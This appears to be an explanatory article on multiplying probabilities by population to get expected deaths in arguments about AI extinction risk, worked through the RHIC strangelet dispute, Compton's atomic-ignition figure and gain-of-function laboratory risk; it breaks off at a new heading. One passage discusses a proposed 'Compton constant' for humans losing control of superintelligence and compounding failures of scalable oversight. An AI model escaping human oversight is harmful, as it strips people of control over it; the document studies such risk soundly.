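# Expected-death arithmetic in arguments about AI risk

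## What an expected death is and how the sum is done

The expected deaths from a disaster are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, people often multiply a small change in the probability of extinction by the number of people alive and report the product as lives lost or saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, a decision that raises the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, adds 0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000 expected deaths.

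Risk analysts use the statistically expected number of deaths as a measure for accidents of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the meanings of "risk", alongside the probability of something unwanted. The measure is attractive in arguments about extinction because the probability is multiplied by such a large loss. Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that when the possible loss is this large, even a tiny reduction in its probability could plausibly have a very high expected value.

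Writers on AI risk measure changes in probability in units of very different sizes. A percentage point is an absolute change of one in a hundred, such as from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. A basis point, a term from finance, is a hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom, a term coined in the AI safety community, is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe.

| Change in probability | As a fraction | Expected deaths if everyone dies |
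|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 1 in 100 | 82 million |
| One basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| One microdoom | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 |

Many writers round the population to 8 billion, which turns the last column into 80 million, 800,000 and 8,000. Demographers' figures differ slightly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projection of 8.2 billion for July 2026, and an opinion article, IPS's *Planet Earth’s Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026), gives 8.3 billion. The choice of population figure changes the product by a few per cent at most, while the probability can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

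### The average and the likeliest outcome

"Expected" is a technical term here. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the value x₁ has probability p₁, the value x₂ has probability p₂ and so on, the expected value is p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … If a disaster has probability p of killing everyone in a population of N, and otherwise kills no one, the expected number of deaths is (p × N) + ((1 − p) × 0), which is p × N. The physicist Kent (2000) applied this formula to the hypothetical danger of a particle collider destroying the Earth in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

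An expected value need not be a possible outcome. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each run a 0.1 per cent risk of dying in an operation. The expected number of deaths is 0.2, although the actual number must be a whole number. If the divers' risks are independent, the chance that all 200 survive is about 82 per cent (0.999 to the power of 200).

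A 0.01 per cent risk of extinction is a more extreme case. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 nobody dies of it, and in the remaining case 8.2 billion people do. Neither outcome involves 820,000 deaths, so it is false to say that a decision "will kill 820,000 people". Kent similarly points out that, in the everyday sense of "expect", people expect no deaths from an experiment with a small risk, because that is the most likely result.

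Air pollution adds a small risk to the lives of billions of people, and one person's death from it hardly changes anyone else's odds. The Health Effects Institute (2025), a research organisation, attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to polluted air, about 1 in 8 of all deaths worldwide. Doctors cannot tell which heart attacks polluted air caused, so nobody could list the victims. These are statistical deaths, meaning deaths that will almost certainly occur, though nobody can say who will die.

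The near-certainty comes from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials settles close to its expected value. In a town of 10,000 people who each run a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying in a given year, there may be no deaths that year, or one, or three. Among a billion such people there will be about 100,000 deaths, give or take a few hundred, provided the risks are independent. But if epidemiologists have overestimated how deadly fine particles are, the 7.9 million figure is too high, and adding more people would not average out the error, because it affects every person's estimated risk.

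### 820,000 certain deaths against a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction

A pollutant that gave each of the 8.2 billion people alive an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year would cause 820,000 expected deaths. A 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies this year gives the same expected number. Each person's own risk is also the same in both cases, so someone who cared only about their own chance of surviving the year would have no reason to prefer either.

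The spread of possible death tolls is far wider for the extinction risk. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the actual result and the average, is about 900 deaths for the pollutant, so its toll will almost surely fall between 817,000 and 823,000. For the extinction risk it is about 82 million, a hundred times the expected number of deaths. The most likely outcome is hundreds of thousands of deaths from the pollutant but none from the extinction risk. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a loss that a count of present deaths leaves out.

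Whether this should change how bad the two prospects are depends on assumptions about value. Kent argues from two principles that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain deaths of 820,000 people. The first is that the average badness per death does not fall as the number of deaths rises. Since 8.2 billion is 10,000 times 820,000, killing everyone must then be at least 10,000 times as bad as killing 820,000 people, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of it must be, on average, at least as bad as the 820,000 deaths. The second is risk aversion, which holds that a gamble is worth no more than the average of its outcomes, so the uncertainty cannot make the small chance less bad than that average.

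Both principles are open to challenge. A government might hold that it matters a great deal to avoid killing anyone for sure, and so prefer the gamble that will probably hurt nobody. Risk aversion is also contested in the theory of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, which tells people to maximise the average value of the outcomes, as the prevailing view, and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* sets out a reply to this challenge. Each choice is one in a very long sequence over which luck evens out, so a risk-averse theory ends up recommending the same choices as a risk-neutral one in nearly all practical cases. That reply seems to fit extinction badly, since extinction would cut the sequence short.

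Kent's conclusion conflicts with how society usually behaves. In a 2016 paper summarised by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Marc Lipsitch and Nicholas Evans argued that people usually take more care over "predictable" statistical lives, where they can forecast the number of deaths fairly accurately, than over "unpredictable" ones, where most likely no one will die. They attribute the neglect partly to common estimation methods that understate low probabilities, and partly to incentives that make it rational for an individual or a firm to act as if a small risk were smaller than it is. They find no ethical reason for the difference. On their view, 820,000 expected deaths deserve the same care whichever way they arise. This claim is weaker than Kent's, but it still rules out dismissing an extinction risk merely because the extinction probably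 won't happen. Doubt about whether the risk really is 1 in 10,000 is a separate and often better reason to give it less weight.

The same paper also points out that deaths unpredictable to one decision-maker can become predictable across a whole society. If a thousand factories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal explosion this year, each owner can expect a quiet year, but the country can expect about one explosion. The risk of extinction does not average out in this way. Suppose people take 10,000 separate decisions, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. Each decision has an expected toll of 820,000 deaths, but the actual outcome is either that nothing happens, with a probability of about 37 per cent, or that everyone dies, with a probability of about 63 per cent. The expected toll of all the decisions together is about 5.2 billion. Adding up the 10,000 separate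 tolls gives 8.2 billion, which is too high because it counts the same people's deaths more than once. Adding tolls in this way is roughly accurate only while the total probability stays small.

### Which probability goes into the sum

Most mistakes with expected deaths happen before the multiplication. Speakers tend to run together four pairs of things.

A person's p(doom) is their own probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A p(doom) of 10 per cent, if all of it were extinction, would correspond to 820 million expected deaths, but nobody faces a decision that would remove the whole risk. The number of expected deaths a decision averts depends on how much it changes the probability. A company that lowers the probability from 10 to 9.99 per cent by delaying a product averts 820,000 expected deaths, and it would avert just as many by lowering it from 1 to 0.99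 per cent. A person's p(doom) therefore doesn't determine their figure for a particular decision, which could be large even if they think extinction unlikely, or near zero even if they think it likely.

A change in risk can be absolute or relative, and "a 1 per cent cut" can mean either. Starting from a risk of 10 per cent, an absolute cut leaves 9 per cent and averts 82 million expected deaths, while a relative cut leaves 9.9 per cent and averts 8.2 million. The gap widens as the starting risk falls. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates that a cut of 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million expected lives. This is correct if the cut is a tenth of a percentage point, but a relative cut of 0.1 per cent in a 10 per cent risk would save only 820,000.

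An upper bound on a risk limits how large the risk could be, while an estimate gives its likely size. Physicists argued that a collider was safe because the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. If the risk from such collisions were above a certain level, the Moon would probably no longer exist. Kent stresses that this reasoning gives only an upper bound, and that the true probability could be anywhere below it, including zero. Multiplying the bound by the population therefore gives the most deaths one should expect, and leaving out the words "at most" turns a safety argument into a forecast of harm. Kent does think the bound is useful as a test, because people who mean to rely on it alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high.

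Finally, existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, and only the probability of extinction can be multiplied by the whole population. Greaves gives examples that people would survive: an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the world, a nuclear war from which advanced civilisation never recovers, and a change in climate that permanently leaves the Earth able to support far fewer people. Some of these would kill billions and others might kill few. Greaves notes that even the human species could end without anyone being killed, if humans slowly evolved into something else. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI over the next hundred years is a probability of existential catastrophe, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* records. Multiplying it by 8.2 billion gives 820 million deaths, which is right only if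 every such catastrophe kills everybody. If half of the probability were for a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody, the figure would be 410 million. The microdoom's 8,200 expected deaths also assume that doom means extinction.

### Five questions

Someone who meets one of these sums in an argument can learn most of what it is worth by asking the following.

1. Where does the probability come from? Somebody may have counted past accidents, built a model, polled experts, derived a bound or guessed. The product is no more reliable than its source, although "820,000" looks a good deal more exact than "perhaps one in ten thousand".

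2. Is it the marginal effect of this decision, meaning the difference the decision makes given what everyone else does? If a laboratory declines to build a dangerous system and a rival builds the same system three months later, the laboratory has bought three months. That could be worth something, but it is not worth the whole risk from the system.

3. Does anyone know its sign? Many decisions might either raise or lower the risk. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a policy lowers the probability of extinction by one basis point and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by one. The net change is a fifth of a basis point, or 164,000 expected deaths averted. At even odds it is zero.

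4. Does the other side of the comparison use the same unit? A delay in AI development may avert expected deaths from extinction and also hold back a medicine, in which case there are deaths on both sides and both need counting. Where the cost is money, the comparison needs a price per life, such as the roughly 10 million dollars that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives for policymakers in the United States.

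5. Would the decision change if the probability were ten times smaller? Expected deaths shrink in step with the probability, so 820,000 would become 82,000. Set against a cost of 1,000 lives, both figures favour the same choice, and nobody needs to settle the probability any more finely. Set against a cost of 300,000 lives they favour opposite choices, and the two sides will have to argue about the probability itself.

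## The collider dispute over 120 expected deaths

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. Then, apparently as an afterthought, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that a collider might produce strangelets.

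Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, which are heavier, and some theorists have speculated that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. According to theory, a strangelet is more likely to have a positive charge, in which case it would gather electrons like any other nucleus and do no harm. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how this could end with a strangelet of roughly the Earth's mass and a radius of about 100 metres.

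Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his remark set off a surge of press inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and the *Sunday Times* ran an article headlined "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They published their findings in October in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999). Dar, De Rújula and Heinz did a separate analysis at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which was planning its own heavy-ion experiment.

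The panel thought the theory alone was enough. For a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable without outside pressure, very small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last, a collision would have to make one, and that lump would have to be most stable with a negative charge. Busza and colleagues considered each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier searches had found no strangelets. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) also reviews this history. For one representative dangerous strangelet, the panel put the chance of RHIC producing it at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. But physicists could not calculate the behaviour of strange matter with much confidence, so both groups looked for evidence that did not depend on those calculations.

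### Bounds from the Moon and from exploding stars

Cosmic rays are fast nuclei from space, and some are iron or heavier. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they hit the iron in its soil directly. Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ iron-iron collisions had happened there over five billion years, at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator could match. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

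Suppose each collision has a chance p of making a dangerous strangelet. Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon should then have made 10²⁸ × p of them. Most would have broken up, because the debris of these collisions moves very fast. The panel allowed for this by dividing the number by a million, to get 10²² × p. Since the Moon still exists, this number is presumably no more than about one, so p is no more than about 10⁻²². Over the collider's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the chance of disaster is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 2 in 100 billion.

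That bound assumes that low-energy iron collisions make strangelets at least as readily as RHIC's gold collisions. The panel had theoretical reasons to believe this, but the bound is much weaker without it. If only collisions at RHIC's own energy count, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000. If one of the nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, too few suitable collisions have happened on the Moon, and the bound rises to 1, which means it rules nothing out.

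Dar and colleagues worried that a strangelet made on the Moon would move so fast that it might always break up, whereas one made in RHIC, where two beams of equal energy meet head-on, could emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from these would stay near where they formed, mix with the surrounding gas and end up inside new stars. They calculated that the chance of a star of the Sun's mass containing one was about 10¹⁶ × p. A strangelet that consumed its star quickly would set off something like a supernova, and a typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by 50 per cent, which puts p below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was to make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so its risk would be below 2 in a billion a year,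 or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

| Source and evidence | Main assumption | Bound on the risk over ten years | Most expected deaths among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, the Moon | Iron nuclei suffice, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Busza and colleagues, the Moon | One nucleus must be as heavy as gold, at the older energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
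| Busza and colleagues, the Moon | Iron nuclei suffice, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, supernovae | Strangelets consume stars and planets quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, starlight | Strangelets consume them over billions of years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

The last column applies the multiplication that Kent, the Cambridge physicist, used against both groups. The method suits the bottom row poorly because in the slow case the Earth might last for most of a billion years, and nobody alive in 1999 would be killed.

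### "A comfortable margin of error"

Both groups at first presented their bounds as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", a figure that comes from dividing one by the annual bound of 2 in a billion. If the true risk were as high as the bound, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over 500 million years of running would be one, and the chance of at least one, enough to destroy the Earth, would be about 63 per cent.

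The bounds in the panel's first version were ten times weaker than those in the table. Kent reports that the panel described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people, the first bound allows 600,000 expected deaths. The four physicists probably would not have written this if they had done the multiplication.

In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how they went wrong. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of survival would be e to the power of −10,000, which is effectively zero. But if the chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have received only one, and its chance of survival would be about 37 per cent. The Moon's existence is therefore excellent evidence against a near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against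 a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, excluding a risk with 95 per cent confidence would require making the lunar bounds about three times weaker, and the 60,000 in the table would become 180,000.

After criticism from Kent, the panel removed the reassuring descriptions. In the revised version, it explicitly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable and based its case for safety on theory. Kent noted in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), that the panel had changed its position considerably, since it now also accepted that strangelets with unlucky properties could invalidate all the bounds. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to come to rest in the collider's shielding but decay long before it could reach a new star, in which case the supernova rate would provide no evidence about it.

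The revision had little effect outside physics. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original arguments, and Brookhaven did not seek authorisation again or publicise the change. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

### Certain to kill 120

Kent's argument starts with the two principles described earlier, that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one and that a gamble is worth no more than the average of its outcomes. He supports the second by noting that people pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back and that investors demand a higher return for a riskier asset. If both principles hold, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

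Kent imagines that everyone knew running RHIC would kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation hazard, and nobody else. He thinks it clear that no government would have authorised it, and guesses that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below about ten. A risk as high as the bound would therefore have been unacceptable too. For the risk to be called negligible, the expected toll would have to be well below one death, which means a probability far below 1.6 in 10 billion.

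This test has the advantage of needing no separate estimate of what the physics was worth. A reader who says that 120 certain deaths would be too many has already weighed them against the benefits of RHIC. Kent accepts that a fuller comparison of harms and benefits might justify taking some risk, since the research could lead to discoveries that save lives. But the laboratory had argued that there was no risk worth discussing, not that the benefits justified taking one.

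Kent then looked for a stricter standard in existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site stay below 1 in 100,000 a year for the people most exposed, and that operators keep reducing it until it fell below 1 in a million. Kent assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. A one-in-a-million chance of five deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, and dividing by 6 billion people gives a little under 10⁻¹⁵. By this standard, an acceptable annual risk of killing everyone should be well below that figure. The supernova bound is two million times higher, and Kent made the limit much stricter still by counting future generations.

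The step from five people to 6 billion is open to doubt. The Board's figures limit the risk to individuals in the exposed group. If we read them as a rule about how much danger one person should have to bear, the supernova bound easily meets it, since 2 in a billion a year is 500 times smaller than one in a million. Kent's much lower limit assumes that a regulator also cares about total expected deaths, so that a hazard becomes less acceptable the more people it threatens. This extra assumption seems reasonable, and many people would agree with it, but it accounts for nearly all of the gap between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵.

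Several people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk is perhaps tolerable if it is below the chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity with extinction hits the Earth, which is very roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that unavoidable dangers don't normally excuse avoidable ones. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. RHIC also doesn't clearly pass the asteroid test, because the supernova bound on its risk is about twice the threshold.

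### The reply that the sum is "absurd"

Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent treats this as a failure to understand elementary risk analysis. This criticism is a little unfair, because a similar objection is sensible.

The sensible objection is that the 120 comes from an upper bound on the risk. The figure is so large because Dar and colleagues deliberately set aside most of what they knew and made the most pessimistic choice at almost every step. They assumed, against expectation, that strangelets emerge nearly at rest and that only nuclei as heavy as gold or lead can make them. If they had assumed that iron could too, their limit would have been many orders of magnitude lower. Kent agrees that it is only a bound, and adds that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero.

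What remains of the criticism is narrower and, I think most readers would agree, correct.

The two groups had presented their bounds as sufficient on their own, and anyone who relies only on a bound must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the bound allows. The claim about 500 million safe years also depended on multiplying the annual bound by a number of years. If that calculation is legitimate, so is multiplying a bound by the number of people at risk to get expected deaths.

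The figure of 120 expected deaths could not settle whether to run RHIC, but it did show that the argument from supernovae was not a sufficient basis for the decision without support from theory. Kent's proposals were modest: more theoretical work, perhaps a cautious programme of preliminary experiments, limits on acceptable risk agreed in advance, and reviewers with no stake in the collider.

### Spreading risk fairly

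Kent's first principle, that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, conflicts with a result that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney published in 1980. The conflict arises for a government that ranks policies by their possible death tolls and prefers to spread a danger evenly rather than concentrate it on a few people. For example, two people whose fates are independent might share a total risk of death of 20 percentage points. If one of them bears all of it, there is an 80 per cent chance of no deaths, a 20 per cent chance of one, and no chance of two. If each bears 10 points, the chances of no deaths, one death and two deaths are 81, 18 and 1 per cent. The expected toll is 0.2 in both cases.

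When the government chooses the even split, it lowers the chance of one death by two points and raises the chances of no deaths and of two deaths by one point each. It can prefer that trade only if it considers two deaths less than twice as bad as one, which is the reverse of Kent's premise. If the same pattern held up to 6 billion deaths, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone would be less bad than 120 certain deaths.

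The pattern need not hold that far. A government could think the second death slightly less bad than the first and still think the deaths of the last billion people far worse than their share of the total, because nobody would be left. It could also value fairness separately from the badness of each death toll, and a collider disaster would expose everybody to the same risk anyway. The result does undermine the suggestion that Kent's premise is simply part of being rational, and with it the claim that the gamble must be at least as bad as the 120 deaths. Someone who rejects the premise can still consider the two equally bad, or find 120 expected deaths worrying.

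### When the argument is likelier to be wrong than the disaster is to happen

The panel's fallback was a theoretical argument, which gives a far lower figure. Multiplying a chance of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ by 6 billion people gives about 10⁻²⁵ expected deaths, which would end the discussion if taken at face value.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take it at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. Then

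P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed at only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This brings the total risk to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. With 6 billion people, the expected toll rises from 6 to about 6,000.

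A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. Kent's own paper contained a small error, giving the panel's weakest bound as twice its true size until a correction in 2015.

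In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so people would find the Earth intact even in a universe where such disasters were common. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this effect using evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year.

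Ord and colleagues correctly present this as a demonstrated failure, but the repaired argument gave a bound about 2,000 times lower than the supernova one. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't by itself show that there is a danger. P(X|¬A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nobody has good data for it. If a reader puts the chance that the theory is flawed at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster in that case at 1 in 1,000, RHIC's expected toll is about 6,000 deaths. If the second number is 1 in a billion, the expected toll is 0.006. The panel's figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ is too small to affect either result.

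The same uncertainty affects Ord and colleagues' argument about the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's larger machine. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, and the chance of a flaw in the safety report is as low as 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues say it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist could answer that most flawed safety arguments concern things that are safe anyway, and that 0.15 per cent is generous for a disaster that requires several unlikely conditions at once, though neither side can prove its number.

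Under the formula, making the same calculation more precise would hardly help, because P(¬A), the probability that the argument is unsound, would stay the same. Adding a second argument that could be sound even if the first failed would help a great deal. The 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. The first was that the black holes should evaporate. The second was that, even if they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge. They would have to shed it quickly for the collider's black holes to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless. The third was that, even if the black holes were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that the harm they could do was limited. For RHIC, the theoretical argument and the evidence from space were only partly separate because, as Kent points out, the bounds drawn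 from that evidence also rest on theoretical assumptions.

### Compton's three in a million

Physicists had faced a similar question during the Second World War, when scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and colleagues concluded in a report that it would not. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. She reported him as saying that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

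With a world population of roughly 2.3 billion in 1945, a probability of three in a million gives about 7,000 expected deaths. But the probability has no known source. Kent found no estimate of the risk in the Los Alamos report, or any basis for deriving one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so it made no sense to assign a probability at all.

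Compton apparently never corrected the interview, and Kent infers that he probably did give the figure. If so, he thought the war effort could justify at most about a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world, but the figure is not a reliable estimate of the risk the bomb actually posed.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence. They call the Compton story apocryphal and give his threshold as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure that Kent found in the interview. They hope that tests of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones will eventually let researchers calculate the probability. They note that current estimates vary widely, from the negligible probability given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun to the 10 to 20 per cent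 given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

Engels and colleagues also point out that such a risk may recur. If each new round of supervision carries the same independent chance of failure, the chance of staying in control shrinks with every round. It would fall to half after about 23,000 rounds if the chance of failure were 3 × 10⁻⁵ per round, and in fewer than seven if it were 10 per cent. Calculating expected deaths from any of these figures also requires the probability that losing control would kill everyone, which the Compton constant does not include.

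## Expected deaths from a year of work in a pathogen laboratory

The physicists who reviewed RHIC had no past disasters to count, so they could only put an upper limit on the risk. Laboratory workers, however, sometimes catch the pathogens they study, and American laboratories have reported some of these infections to the government. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used those reports to estimate the expected deaths from a year's work on influenza viruses that are both deadly and easily spread.

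The work is "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters hope it will show which natural viruses are closest to causing a pandemic, while opponents fear that an accident could start one.

### From four infections to a death toll

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied four numbers. The first was the rate of infections in laboratories licensed to handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most strictly. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That gives a rate of at least 0.2 per cent a year. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because the 2,044 includes laboratories at other safety levels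 and no separate count of those was public.

| Input | Low | High | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% | Reported infections |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% | Models of outbreaks |
| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% | A weakened virus; known human cases of H5N1 bird flu |
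| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.6 million | The product, with rounding |

The first two inputs give a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance that a year of work in one laboratory starts a pandemic. The last two give a death toll of between 20 million and 1.6 billion.

These figures come from an erratum. The original article gave a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion and expected deaths of 2,000 to 1.4 million. The lower figures were inconsistent, because 0.01 per cent of 2 million is 200, not 2,000. The erratum corrected this by raising the lowest death toll to 20 million and leaving the 2,000 expected deaths unchanged. It also raised both upper figures by about a seventh.

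The top of the final range is 800 times the bottom, and none of that gap comes from the infection records. The fatality rate accounts for a factor of 60. Counting past accidents could not reduce the uncertainty in that rate, because it applies to a virus that may not exist yet.

A second set of records, from laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, showed a higher rate of three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time years. At that rate, each full-time worker would cause roughly 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths a year.

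Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and asked others to challenge it. They noted that it might overstate the risk, because most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards and because a virus that spreads between animals may not spread between people. It might instead understate the risk if the research moved to countries with laxer standards.

### Fouchier's one in a million

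Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam did this kind of research, replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that historical averages ignored his laboratory's precautions. He put the chance of an infection there below one in a million a year, about 2,000 times lower than the 0.2 per cent. The difference comes from five changes.

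| Change | Divides the rate by |
|---|---|
| None of the four infections involved a virus, so count fewer than one | 4 |
| Count people: 10 have access in Rotterdam, against about 34 in the average laboratory | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| All five | about 2,000 |

He then divided the chance of onward transmission by 20,000. Vaccinated and treated workers would shed a hundredth as much virus, quarantine would cut their contacts from about a hundred people to one at most, and the viruses would pass between people at most half as easily as pandemic influenza. Combining the two estimates, he expected an infection to spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. Even with a death toll of 1.6 billion, that is only about 0.05 expected deaths a year.

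Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, went back to the rate of 2 in 1,000. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, was concerned with infections that nobody detects or reports, and assumed that these have already reached the community. Klotz supposed a 10 per cent chance that such an infection causes a pandemic, and a pandemic that infects a fifth of 7 billion people and kills a tenth of them, which is 140 million deaths. If P is the chance of an infection escaping in one laboratory-year, then

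expected deaths = P × 0.1 × 140 million = P × 14 million.

Fouchier's rate of one in a million gives 14 expected deaths, and a rate of 2 in 1,000 gives 28,000. Only the rate changed, so the results differ by the same factor of 2,000 as the rates.

Klotz thought even 14 deaths a year was too many, because no board that reviews research on human subjects would approve a project with that many potential deaths. This resembles Kent's test for the collider, but the figure of 14 is itself a problem, because Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but not his much lower chance of spread, which was the larger part of Fouchier's case. Fouchier (2015), *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, put that chance at about 1 in 100,000. Using that number instead of 10 per cent reduces the expected deaths from 14 to 0.0014 a year.

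Fouchier also disputed Klotz's guess that 30 laboratories did such work, saying that just over a handful did. The number of laboratories affects the total but not the figure for a single laboratory.

### Which inputs anyone could check
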